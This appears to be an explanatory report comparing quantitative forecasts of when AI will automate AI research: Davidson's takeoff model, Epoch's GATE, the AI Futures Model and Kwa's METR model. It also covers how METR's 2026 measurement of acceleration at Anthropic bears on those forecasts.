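The date also comes about two years earlier if training budgets grow faster than Cotra assumed, and about five years earlier if AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer. Davidson calculates that by the time developers can train an AI that does everything, they could run about ten trillion copies of it, so they would have plenty of computing power for extra thinking. This could lower the training requirement by one to three orders of magnitude.

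Davidson also varied each input from a cautious to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed, and ranked the inputs by their effect on the transition. The compute requirement had the largest effect, followed by the gap, the penalty for running research in parallel, the returns to software research, and how much easier AI research is to automate than other work. The strength of bottlenecks between tasks ranked sixth, ahead of the trade-off with thinking time. Because the test changed one input at a time, it can't show whether bottlenecks matter more when, for example, the gap is wide and AI spends years doing only part of the work.

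The relative ease of automating research affects the length of the economy-wide transition partly because it determines how much research AI can already do at the start. If AI can do 40% of research tasks when it can do 20% of tasks in the wider economy, the feedback loop is well under way when the transition begins. The median economy-wide transition takes 2.9 years, compared with 4.3 years for the transition from 20% to 100% of research tasks.

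The speed of the transition also affects how much warning people would get from economic growth. The *Takeoff speeds report* considers Paul Christiano's test of whether world output doubles over four years before it starts to double within one. This happens in 74% of draws with the higher requirement, but in only 49% with the lower one.

Davidson's own forecast is wider than the simulation's. He adds about ten percentage points to the probability of a transition in under a year, in case AI improves in a sudden jump. Otherwise, he makes transitions about 30% longer, because the model leaves out delays in deploying AI and the work of gathering data. The median stays at three years, and the 90th percentile rises from 12.5 to 20 years.

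### GATE and the investment decision

The Full Takeoff Model assumes that spending speeds up at the 6% threshold, rather than deriving this from companies' reasons for investing. Davidson calls such assumptions "hacky". In Epoch AI's GATE, released in 2025, an imaginary planner instead divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital and AI in the way that makes a representative household best off. The money for AI pays for chips, hardware research and software research.

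Epoch AI's equation for software resembles the ones in earlier sections, except that the research input is money:

growth rate of software = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

I is spending on software research, φ has the same role as β, and θ sets the overall pace. The growth rate also falls as software approaches its limits. For example, if software can improve by a factor of a million in total, a thousandfold improvement covers half the distance on a logarithmic scale and halves the growth rate, in addition to the usual diminishing returns.

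When research input is measured in money, AI can speed up research by making the world richer or by leading the planner to spend a larger share of output on research. The second can act much sooner. With λ = 0.6, the value used by Davidson and Houlden, software progress speeds up by only 6% if AI raises world output by 10% and research spending rises in proportion. If the planner instead devotes ten times as large a share of output to software research, progress becomes four times as fast without any economic growth. The share can rise this much because AI investment starts out as a small part of output. For comparison, AI that directly automated half of all research tasks would at least double research input and make progress at least 1.5 times as fast.

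In GATE, a forecast for the next few years depends heavily on how willing people are to invest in advance. The model's planner weighs benefits that may be many years away, whereas real investors may doubt the forecast, struggle to borrow, or lose part of the gains to competitors. To account for the gains lost to competitors, Epoch AI includes an optional "wedge" that reduces the payoff from research investment. The wedge also reduces the benefit to society, so Epoch AI regards it as a conservative test.

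The planner does not buy all the chips at once because faster expansion raises the cost per chip. Suppose, for illustration, that the extra cost per chip is proportional to the speed of expansion and that the parameter setting its size is one year. Adding chips at a yearly rate equal to the existing stock then costs 1.5 times the normal price per chip, and adding them at three times that rate costs 2.5 times the normal price. An error in this parameter can therefore make the forecast date later even if the planner is willing to spend.

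Epoch AI identifies complementarity between tasks (σ below 1) as a key assumption. The model also treats all AI training as one continuous run. This is clearly unrealistic, but Epoch expects it to have little effect because compute grows so fast that the latest additions make up most of the total.

The strength of the bottleneck also depends on whether people can change jobs. By default, workers in GATE move freely to tasks that AI can't do. Epoch AI also offers the opposite extreme, in which nobody moves, and considers both unrealistic. At σ = 0.61 and with unlimited AI labour, automating half of all tasks multiplies effective labour by 5.9 if people can move and by 3.0 if they can't. At 90% automation, the multipliers are about 370 and 37. Slow retraining could therefore prevent most of the gain from AI when automation is nearly complete.

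Land and natural resources could also limit growth. If they account for a tenth of production and can't grow, doubling both labour and capital raises output by 87%. After ten such doublings, output is about half what it would have been without this limit.

None of this needs to delay a company that is automating its own coding. The *Takeoff speeds report* similarly finds that, in the Full Takeoff Model, AI's effect on chip spending through economic growth overtakes the planned rise in human investment only when AI has automated about 45% of tasks, compared with 25% for its effect on software and hardware research. This economic loop matters more for forecasts that put full automation in the 2030s or later, when the leading companies could run out of money to expand at their recent pace.

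### What updated inputs give

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project reported that the Full Takeoff Model, which originally gave 2040 with Davidson's settings, had a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. Compute and algorithms had both improved faster than Davidson had assumed. The project also reported that GATE gave 2034 with its median inputs. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues put the central estimates of compute-based models in the 2030s.

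One forecaster revised the Full Takeoff Model using evidence up to the end of 2024. The original settings had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, but the measured rate was about 12-fold. Correcting this alone moved the forecast for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering only the compute requirement, from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 operations, moved it from 2040 to 2032. Making both changes gave late 2028. The forecaster then allowed for slower growth and other uncertainties, and ended with an average of 2030 and scenarios ranging from 2026 to 2035.

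The new inputs moved the date of the transition by 12 years but shortened the transition itself only from about four years to two to three. Most of the correction concerned how far AI had already come and how quickly people were scaling it up, which affects the years before the transition more than the transition itself.

Faster growth also makes the date less sensitive to the requirement. At 2.5-fold a year, each extra order of magnitude takes two and a half years. At 12-fold it takes 11 months. A disagreement over a factor of 1,000, which was worth 12 years in the later part of Cotra's forecast, is then worth less than three. (If growth in compute slows around 2030, the requirement will matter more again for anything that hasn't arrived by then.)

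The revised requirement is based on what AI could do at the end of 2024 instead of on the brain. The forecaster guessed that AI at that point could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, estimated that the leading models had used about 10^27 effective operations, and added the orders of magnitude needed to reach 100%. On Davidson's scale, going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude, so starting at 2.5% leaves a little over five. This is probably a better starting point than a comparison with neurons, because researchers can check it as AI takes on more work. But the 2.5% is imprecise, and the forecaster considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable.

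In Davidson's original model, the compute required for full automation was fixed, so a wider gap meant that AI began helping earlier and full automation came sooner. Measuring the gap upwards from what AI can do today reverses this effect, because a wider gap then raises that requirement. The forecaster's most cautious scenario widened the gap from six to eight orders of magnitude, which raised the requirement a hundredfold and helped to push full automation into the mid-2030s.

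Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 allows a rough estimate of how much the timeline now depends on the size of the gap. The estimate treats that figure as the start of Davidson's transition, although the figure covers one company's research rather than the world economy. At 12-fold growth a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude would take 3.7 years to cross without further speed-up from AI, so the transition would end in spring 2030. Davidson's simulations suggest that AI's help makes the crossing about 2.5 times as fast, which would move the end to early 2028. Across the plausible range of one to eight orders of magnitude, the crossing takes between four months and three years with that help, and between 11 months and more than seven years without it.

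The AI Futures Project prefers to estimate how far AI still has to go by extrapolating AI's measured performance, as its own successor model does. That model still projects effective compute, as the older models did. But in most of its simulations, most of the progress comes from software, so its forecast depends less on how many chips companies can buy than Cotra's did.

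## The AI Futures Model and METR's simpler alternative

The AI Futures Model simulates a leading AI company's progress from the present to superintelligence in three stages. First, AI takes over the company's coding and becomes an Automated Coder (AC). Its research taste then improves until it matches the best human researcher's, which makes it a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the last stage, AI does all the research, and the model simulates how quickly it improves itself. The same equations apply in all three stages, but the inputs that matter most change.

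### How the stages work

The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve as effective compute grows. To place the curve, the forecasters estimate how much AI speeds up coding today and how much effective compute AC will need. They originally estimated the compute needed for AC by extrapolating METR's time horizon, which has no other role in the model, but since August 2026 they have preferred to extrapolate coding uplift. The curve levels off at 105% rather than 100%, so AI takes over the last coding task at a finite level of effective compute.

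In the model, extra coding labour speeds up research much less than proportionally. By default, the model takes the square root of coding labour and combines it with experiment compute, using the compute-bottleneck formula with a ρ of about −0.15. The forecasters' 90% interval for the pace of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times normal, so a company that reaches AC might do research only about twice as fast.

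Research taste multiplies the result:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

In the December 2025 settings, the median researcher has a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, meaning that the experiments they choose are worth 3.7 times as much. Each standard deviation of skill multiplies taste by about 1.5. The forecasters extend this rule beyond the human range, so an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have a taste of about 45. Kwa, who summarised the model before building METR's simpler one, has no idea whether such an AI could choose experiments that well. The forecasters' survey of 12 people roughly supports the rule up to the best human researchers, but it can't test the rule for AI that surpasses them.

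In the AI Futures Model, AI replaces the researchers it outperforms, starting with the weakest, and the company's overall research taste is the average of whoever remains. Better AI taste therefore makes little difference at first and a large difference later. Kwa suspects that averaging undervalues the best researchers, because they set the direction for everyone else. The forecasters had meant to try another formula but ran out of time.

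Jones's law of motion then translates research effort into software growth. In the August 2026 version, the company also has to train a new model before it can use better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

### Which inputs move which milestone

In notes on the published sensitivity analysis, in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kwa writes that the date of AC is very sensitive to how sharply the time-horizon trend curves upward, the trend's current doubling time, and the horizon that AC requires. All three inputs act through a single number, the effective compute needed for AC.

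This is why the forum test described earlier found the same 4.2-year takeoff whether a straighter trend or a slower doubling time had delayed AC to about 2040. The tester also combined the highest horizon requirement the website allowed with a six-month doubling time and a growth factor of 0.95. AC then arrived in August 2040 and superintelligence four years and three months later, in November 2044. In this model, then, for a given AC arrival date, the takeoff is about the same whichever time-horizon assumption delayed AC.

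The time from AC to superintelligence depends most on the taste slope, which measures how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. Kwa lists several other inputs that could each stretch this period beyond six and a half years:

- how much research slows down with a tenth of the experiment compute
- how much faster it would go with unlimited coding labour
- how good AI's taste is when AC arrives
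- how much better the best human researchers' taste is than the median researcher's
- how fast software was improving in 2024
- how far beyond SAR an AI must go to match experts in other fields

Most of these have little to do with time horizons, so a better measurement of the horizon trend could settle much of the argument about AC but leave the takeoff almost as uncertain as before. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought that disputes about how to model the takeoff mattered more than evidence about any parameter's value. He also trusted the model less on takeoff speeds than on the date of AC.

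### Acceleration through taste alone

The forecasters test the strength of the feedback by asking what would happen after full automation if only research taste improved. Suppose each doubling of effective compute produces m doublings of taste. With hardware fixed, effective compute grows only through software, so the growth rate of the software level S is proportional to S^(m−β), where β is the idea difficulty. If m is larger than β, the growth rate rises, which the forecasters call a taste-only singularity.

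Research speed doubles whenever taste doubles, which takes 1/m doublings of software. The time between doublings of research speed therefore changes by a constant ratio:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β/m − 1)

With median settings, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. But these inputs are very uncertain, and doublings get faster in 38% of the model's runs. Under the formula, a doubling can never take less than half as long as the one before, however quickly taste improves.

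Modest changes to the taste inputs can turn the median case from slowing down to speeding up. In August 2026, Lifland raised his estimates of the taste slope and of the best human researchers' taste because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. The table below applies the formula to his August estimates and keeps his December values for everything else. The last column is in multiples of the time the first doubling takes.

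| Median estimates | Taste slope | Best researchers' taste | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.20 | 26 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 1.07 | 14 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 | 7 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.89 | 6 |

Lifland's revision nearly halves the time for ten doublings, and the other two sets of estimates imply that research accelerates. The actual forecasts differ less because the full model includes growth in compute, which helps most when taste improves slowly. Many runs without a taste-only singularity therefore still reach superintelligence quickly. In December, the median run with Lifland's settings took five years to go from AC to superintelligence.

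One reader of the model's announcement questioned whether taste can improve on its own. On this view, taste is a set of rules of thumb that researchers learn from experiments, and it becomes less useful as research moves into unfamiliar territory. Reading every textbook and interviewing every expert would improve an AI's taste only once, and the AI would then need a steady supply of new experiments to keep its taste from declining. If that is right, a shortage of experiment compute would slow the growth of taste as well as the testing of ideas, and the model would overstate how long taste alone could sustain an acceleration.

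### What moved the date by five years

When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its previous model, the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder under Lifland's median settings moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The rebuild is a natural experiment in how much a forecast depends on the model's structure. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five-year delay as follows.

| Change | Approximate delay |
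|---|---|
| Weaker feedback before full coding automation | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input | 1 year |
| Revised parameter estimates | 1 year |

Very little of this came from new data. The forecasters attribute 0.6 years to time horizons at 80% reliability growing more slowly than they had expected. Most of the rest came from changes in how they modelled AI research. The breakdown is approximate because the changes interact. For example, slower growth in compute delays AI progress more once the model includes experiments' need for compute.

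The size of the shift also depends on which version of the old model is used for comparison. The version with a plain exponential time-horizon trend gave September 2028, which makes the delay three and a quarter years. The forecasters preferred the five-year comparison because the new model's trend also curves upward in the median case.

The feedback is weaker partly because the new model includes diminishing returns, which the old model omitted. Without them, AI that permanently doubled research effort would keep software improving twice as fast forever, when the benefit should instead fade.

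Suppose software has been tripling every year, with staff and chips growing just fast enough to sustain that pace, and AI then permanently doubles research effort. Under the old assumption, software would be five years ahead of its previous path after five years. With β at 0.315, progress is 1.55 times as fast as before after one year, 1.33 times after two and 1.1 times after five. At the five-year mark software is 1.7 years ahead, and its lead never grows much beyond two years. In practice AI's contribution keeps rising, which adds new gains as the old ones fade. But moderate help from AI in the years before AC brings AC forward much less than it did in the old model.

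The old model also overestimated how much AI would help in those years. The interpolation bug that titotal's critique exposed explains about half of the gap between the old model's intermediate speed-ups and the new model's. The other half arose because the rule the forecasters had intended was also more optimistic than the new model, which calculates the speed-up from the share of coding tasks that AI can do.

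The estimate of a year's delay from slower input growth assumes that AI progress follows effective compute rather than the calendar. One reader thought this was slightly wrong and pointed to computer chips, whose improvement before 2010 followed calendar time a little more closely than cumulative investment. Another replied that Nagy and colleagues compared such rules across 62 technologies in 2013 and found that cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. The difference was small because production usually grew exponentially. The two rules would give noticeably different AI forecasts only if investment slowed sharply.

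New data soon moved the dates earlier again. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon required for AC from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a plain exponential trend with a four-month doubling time, lowering the required horizon brings AC forward by about six months. Together with the other new data, these changes moved his median for AC about a year and a half earlier. The rebuilding had moved the superhuman coder date later by roughly three times as much.

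### Three forecasts from one model

By August 2026, three forecasters were using the model with their own inputs and then adjusting its results. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gives these dates for AC.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

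The earliest dates are within five months of each other, the medians are about two years apart, and the latest dates are 40 years apart. AC in early 2027 would require recent trends to continue or speed up for a few more months, which all three consider possible. AC after 2050 would mean that those trends had broken down.

Much of the disagreement about late dates comes from personal adjustments rather than the model. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance that AC would arrive by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. This moved the date by which he is 90% sure AC will arrive from soon after January 2035 to January 2050.

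Lifland made a similar adjustment in December 2025. His version of the model gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062, and he adjusted these to mid-2032 and 2085. He gave two main reasons and repeated both in August. The first was that data might become a bottleneck. The model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, and Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would delay AC a little, especially if AI-generated data turn out to be a poor substitute.

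His second reason was that there might be mistakes nobody had found yet. One version of the previous model had put the superhuman coder in December 2028, while Lifland's own median was 2030, and by late 2025 he thought his own date looked better. Allowing for undiscovered errors is sensible after a model with serious ones, but they could just as well make the forecast too late. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all moved their forecasts sharply earlier, to expect SAR in 2027.

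Kokotajlo adjusted his August results the least. He moved the date of AC one month earlier and became slightly more confident because the methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons agreed. He also compared events with *AI 2027*, the scenario he had co-written. The AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo calculated that AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace and in early 2028 at 60%. In December he had moved the model's median one year later, partly out of caution, and had left a 6% chance that no AI would be as capable as a human in almost everything by 2050.

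The adjustments to the takeoff, by contrast, mostly make it faster. The model leaves out automated chip research, chip production and general economic growth, all of which could speed up the later stages. In December Lifland therefore raised the probability of reaching superintelligence within three years of AC from 43% to 60%, but the probability of reaching it within one year only from 26% to 30%. Halstead used a cruder method in August to estimate when AI would match top experts in nearly all fields. He capped the time from AC to that milestone at two, five or ten years in a quarter of runs each, and left it uncapped in the remaining quarter. In a quarter of runs he also required it to take at least six months, in case the model omits unavoidable delays.

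Since August, all three forecasters have forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the group hadn't settled whether to account for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down, and some of the forecasters had assumed no slowdown. Part of any difference between their December and August dates could therefore come from this change rather than from new evidence.

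### Kwa's model with eight parameters

Kwa built the simpler model in about 15 hours, partly because the AI Futures Model's date for AC depended so much on the shape of the time-horizon trend. METR published it in February 2026. Combining the first two of the three equations in the first section gives the growth rate of software:

growth rate of S = (L / (1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Kwa made three deliberately cautious assumptions: capability growth doesn't speed up on its own, AI never automates 100% of research, and plentiful work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. Kwa also made one assumption that favours earlier dates, which is that labour can partly make up for scarce compute without ever hitting a ceiling. This corresponds to ρ = 0 in the formula for compute bottlenecks. Kwa argues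 that this assumption makes little difference, since the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period.

Most of the inputs are educated guesses. Kwa drew each of the following independently from a triangular distribution.

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Share of research tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Idea difficulty, β | 0.3 to 1 |
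| Labour's share of research input, α/(α+ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns to labour and compute, α+ζ | 0.8 to 1 |

Software initially improves fivefold a year. Staff doubles and compute grows 2.6-fold each year until 2029, then both grow more slowly. The median date for 99% automation is 2032. By 2035, most runs have research output at 300 to 3,000 times today's level and software at least a thousand times as efficient, without full automation or superhuman taste.

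That 2032 date is not directly comparable with the AI Futures forecasts for AC. If the AI Futures Model's automation curve, with its 105% ceiling, had the same slope and midpoint as Kwa's, it would reach 100% when Kwa's reached 95%. Getting from 95% to 99% on Kwa's curve would then take nearly two more years at the initial growth rates and a middle value of v. Some of the difference between the two models' dates is therefore a difference in how much human work may remain. (Kwa's milestone also covers all AI research, while AC covers only coding.)

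### Why two inputs dominate

In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, slower automation and steeper diminishing returns delay the date most. Slower automation has a large effect because of the shape of the S-curve. Along a logistic curve, the logarithm of f/(1−f) rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Going from 37.5% automation, the middle of Kwa's starting range, to 99% raises the logarithm of f/(1−f) by 5.1, and the required growth in effective compute depends exponentially on 1/v. The table shows the result if effective compute keeps growing at its initial rate of 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6).

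| 1/v | Growth in effective compute needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,000-fold | 3.0 years |
| 2.85 | 2 million-fold | 5.7 years |
| 4.2 | 2 billion-fold | 8.4 years |

Uncertainty about automation speed alone therefore shifts the forecast by more than five years. Starting at 25% automation instead of 50% adds only 1.2 years at the middle value of 1/v. In the full model, the median date moves back to 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6. At that value, going from 50% to 73% automation takes a 37-fold increase in effective compute.

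Idea difficulty determines how much software growth a given increase in research input can sustain. If research input grows 13-fold over three years, it supports long-run software growth of about 17-fold a year at β = 0.3, but only 2.4-fold at β = 1. The forecast date moves less than these rates suggest because training compute also grows. At β = 0.9, for example, software improves 2.6-fold a year, but effective compute still grows almost sevenfold a year, and Kwa's full model gives a median of 2034.

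Automation acts only through labour, but labour's share of research input hardly matters because effective labour and compute grow by similar amounts. In the model, compute grows about 18-fold by January 2029 and staff eightfold. If AI goes from doing 37.5% of tasks to 70% by then, people concentrate on a little under half as many tasks as before, and their effective labour grows about 17-fold. A weighted combination of 17 and 18 is nearly the same whatever the weights.

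Even when automation is fast, labour's share has only a modest effect on research input. If f reaches 90% by 2029, effective labour grows 50-fold. With α+ζ at 0.9, research input then rises 15-fold if labour's share is 0.12 and 18-fold if it is 0.35. By then the company has much less compute per human or AI researcher than today, which limits the benefit of giving labour more weight.

This result depends on compute continuing to grow quickly. If compute stayed fixed while effective labour grew 50-fold, research input would rise 1.5-fold at the low labour share and 3.4-fold at the high one. The labour share would then matter a lot, as it does in the debate about a software intelligence explosion. Kwa's sensitivity analysis therefore does not show that compute bottlenecks are unimportant.

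The analysis also fixes the rate of algorithmic progress at fivefold a year in January 2026, although Kwa considers this rate a central uncertainty. At threefold, close to the figure Ho and Whitfill used, the middle case in the table above would take 7.1 years instead of 5.7. The compute and staffing projections are fixed too, so the range of dates doesn't show what would happen if investment slowed earlier than Kwa expects.

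### Is the range too narrow?

Kwa thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. A member of the AI Futures team objected that Kwa's model seemed to assign an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040. The critic also doubted that measurements of uplift could narrow the range much, given how little anyone knew about current uplift or how it was changing.

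Kwa partly accepted the objection. Kwa's overall view is more uncertain than the model's range, and a good estimate of the chance of late dates would probably need other simple models designed for slower progress. But Kwa argued that current uplift was evidence against some of those dates, including the 2049 date that the AI Futures Model could give with a plain exponential trend.

The argument starts from that model's estimate that having AI at the start of 2026 was equivalent to having 1.6 times as many software engineers. Under Kwa's simplifying assumptions, this means AI had automated 37.5% of the work. If that share, f, had been at most 20% a year earlier, the logarithm of f/(1−f) had risen by at least 0.88 in one year. Kwa calculated that AI would then reach 95% automation at a time horizon of about 14 years, rather than the 125 years that the AI Futures Model's median settings required.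 That should bring even the slow case forward to before about 2045.

If that logarithm kept rising by 0.88 a year, AI would reach 99% automation in late 2031, close to the model's median. But the critic corrected an outdated estimate of present uplift from 1.6 to 1.8, which moves the date to early 2030, almost two years sooner. The correction helps Kwa's case against late dates, but it also supports the critic's point about precision, because such a small difference in uplift is hard to measure.

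More data can reduce that problem, and the two agreed that uplift might become a better guide than time horizons by the end of 2026. It is harder to check whether automation will keep following the same S-curve. Kwa couldn't test the model against earlier years, because AI did too little of the research before 2025. Uplift measurements so far mostly cover the tasks that were easiest to automate. If the remaining tasks are much harder, the curve will flatten and 99% automation could come long after 2036. Kwa regards this as the main uncertainty left once good uplift data exist.

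## What measured acceleration in 2026 does to the forecasts

In August 2026 forecasters had to infer AI's effect on research from staff surveys, a few experiments and counts of merged code. In November METR published a more direct measurement from inside Anthropic, an estimate of how fast the company was improving its models. Forecasters still had to judge how much of that pace was due to AI.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

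METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before, and why. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from mid-August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free tokens for the work but no payment. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

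The main public evidence of acceleration is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines scores from many tests, most of which have clear goals and checkable answers. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the growth rates as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since. METR puts the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

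Analysing the scores differently, for example by changing the assumptions about how hard the questions are, gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

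METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed when it began in late 2025. One researcher told METR that some ideas used to take a day or two just to code and run, and that AI's help now made it worth trying more of them. Other researchers hand agents ten ideas at once. But AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

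To get the part of the speed-up that AI causes, multiply the extra pace by AI's share of it:

AI-driven speed-up = 1 + AI's share × (overall pace − 1)

With a pace of 1.9 and a share of 80%, this gives 1.7, the figure the AI Futures Project used in its model. A share of 50% would lower it to 1.45. Keeping the share at 80% but using the 1.4 pace would lower it to 1.3.

Outsiders can check the 1.9 against a published curve, but not the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers speed up.

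Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. Its public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, but of less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. A twofold speed-up from AI is also roughly Anthropic's early warning threshold, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed it.

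### From overall pace to labour uplift

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors forecast, now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she works backward in three steps from the overall pace to the speedup of researchers.

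The first step separates software from training compute, which together make up effective compute. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, software must account for all the extra progress:

software speed-up = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) / software's usual share of progress

If software usually supplies two thirds of progress, software progress has to become 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace. If software supplies half, it has to become 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's contribution to it are uncertain.

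The second step separates labour from experiment compute. Cotra gives them equal weight and assumes that extra labour always helps, which is the ρ = 0 case of the compute-bottleneck formula. Research input then grows with the square root of labour, so labour uplift must be the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9. The table shows how the required uplift changes with other weights and stronger bottlenecks if experiment compute stays on its old trend.

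| Labour's weight | ρ | Uplift for software 2x as fast | Uplift for software 3x as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 8 | 27 |
| 1/2 | −0.15 | 4.3 | 11 |
| 1/2 | −0.5 | 5.8 | 42 |
| 1/2 | −1 | impossible | impossible |

A mild bottleneck barely changes Cotra's range. Labour's weight matters more, and Ho and Whitfill's estimate of spending on compute implies a weight of one third. In the last row, research can never quite reach twice its normal pace, however much labour the company has. If AI labour alone has doubled or tripled the pace of software progress, that row must be wrong. The result is much weaker evidence about whether the ceiling is 6, 100 or infinite.

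Cotra's third step allows for diminishing returns. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Suppose software used to triple in efficiency every year and has improved 2.5 times as fast for the past six months. The software is now 2.3 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. With β at 0.315, the AI Futures Model's median, maintaining the pace takes 30% more research input, and therefore 68% more labour. This raises the required uplift from 6.25 to about 10.5, close to Cotra's rough figure of 10. With β at 1, the top of METR's range, the required uplift would be about 32.

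Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12x in October, which Cotra says agrees surprisingly well. This uplift is serial, meaning researchers do everything faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a 4x serial uplift as being as useful as every employee doing four hours of work in each hour. The AI Futures Model treats four times the staff as worth a twofold speed-up, so by that rule a 10x uplift is equivalent to a hundred times as many researchers. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have had the same effect.

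### Whether AI labour explains the acceleration

Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings and showed that a 7x uplift would be enough for an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.6. Tadepalli then worked out what 7x would mean in practice and no longer found it believable. Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up frontier AI. (The 98% follows from the same square-root rule, since a sevenfold speed-up is worth 49 times the staff.)

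The 12x figure is weak evidence against this objection. It comes from informal Slack polls in which employees chose an emoji to show how much the latest model sped them up, and METR treats the answers as very loose evidence. Tadepalli suspects that people who readily report being 12 times as productive wouldn't say they were 1,100% more productive. The employees may also be thinking of their best days. Tadepalli reviewed METR's report in eight hours instead of about a week, a fivefold speed-up that didn't carry over to other work.

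OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its compute. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only 1.3x and an overall speed-up of 1.10x to 1.12x. This is a better question because people have to weigh AI against something they value, but the answer leaves out any uplift GPT-5.2 already gave. If that was 1.5x, for example, the total would be about 2x, still far below 7x.

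If labour uplift is that low, something else must have contributed to Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli's main candidate is experiment compute, which METR didn't rule out. In a model by Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Anthropic also had good reason to expand experiment compute, because more productive researchers can make better use of extra experiments.

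Tadepalli expects experiment compute to be about as important as AI uplift. The 1.24 figure suggests a smaller role for experiment compute, since it would explain roughly a quarter of the extra pace METR found. The distinction still matters for forecasts because a company can give experiments a larger share of its chips only until it runs out of chips to reassign, whereas AI labour can keep improving.

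### How the AI Futures Project used the result

The 1.7 figure came less than three months after the AI Futures Project's August forecasts. In the most aggressive of these, Kokotajlo gave a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. Other forecasters had also expected less. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

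When the group reproduced its *AI 2027* scenario in the model, the speed-up didn't reach 1.7 until about April 2027. On this measure, actual progress was five months ahead of the scenario, although the group had earlier judged it to be behind.

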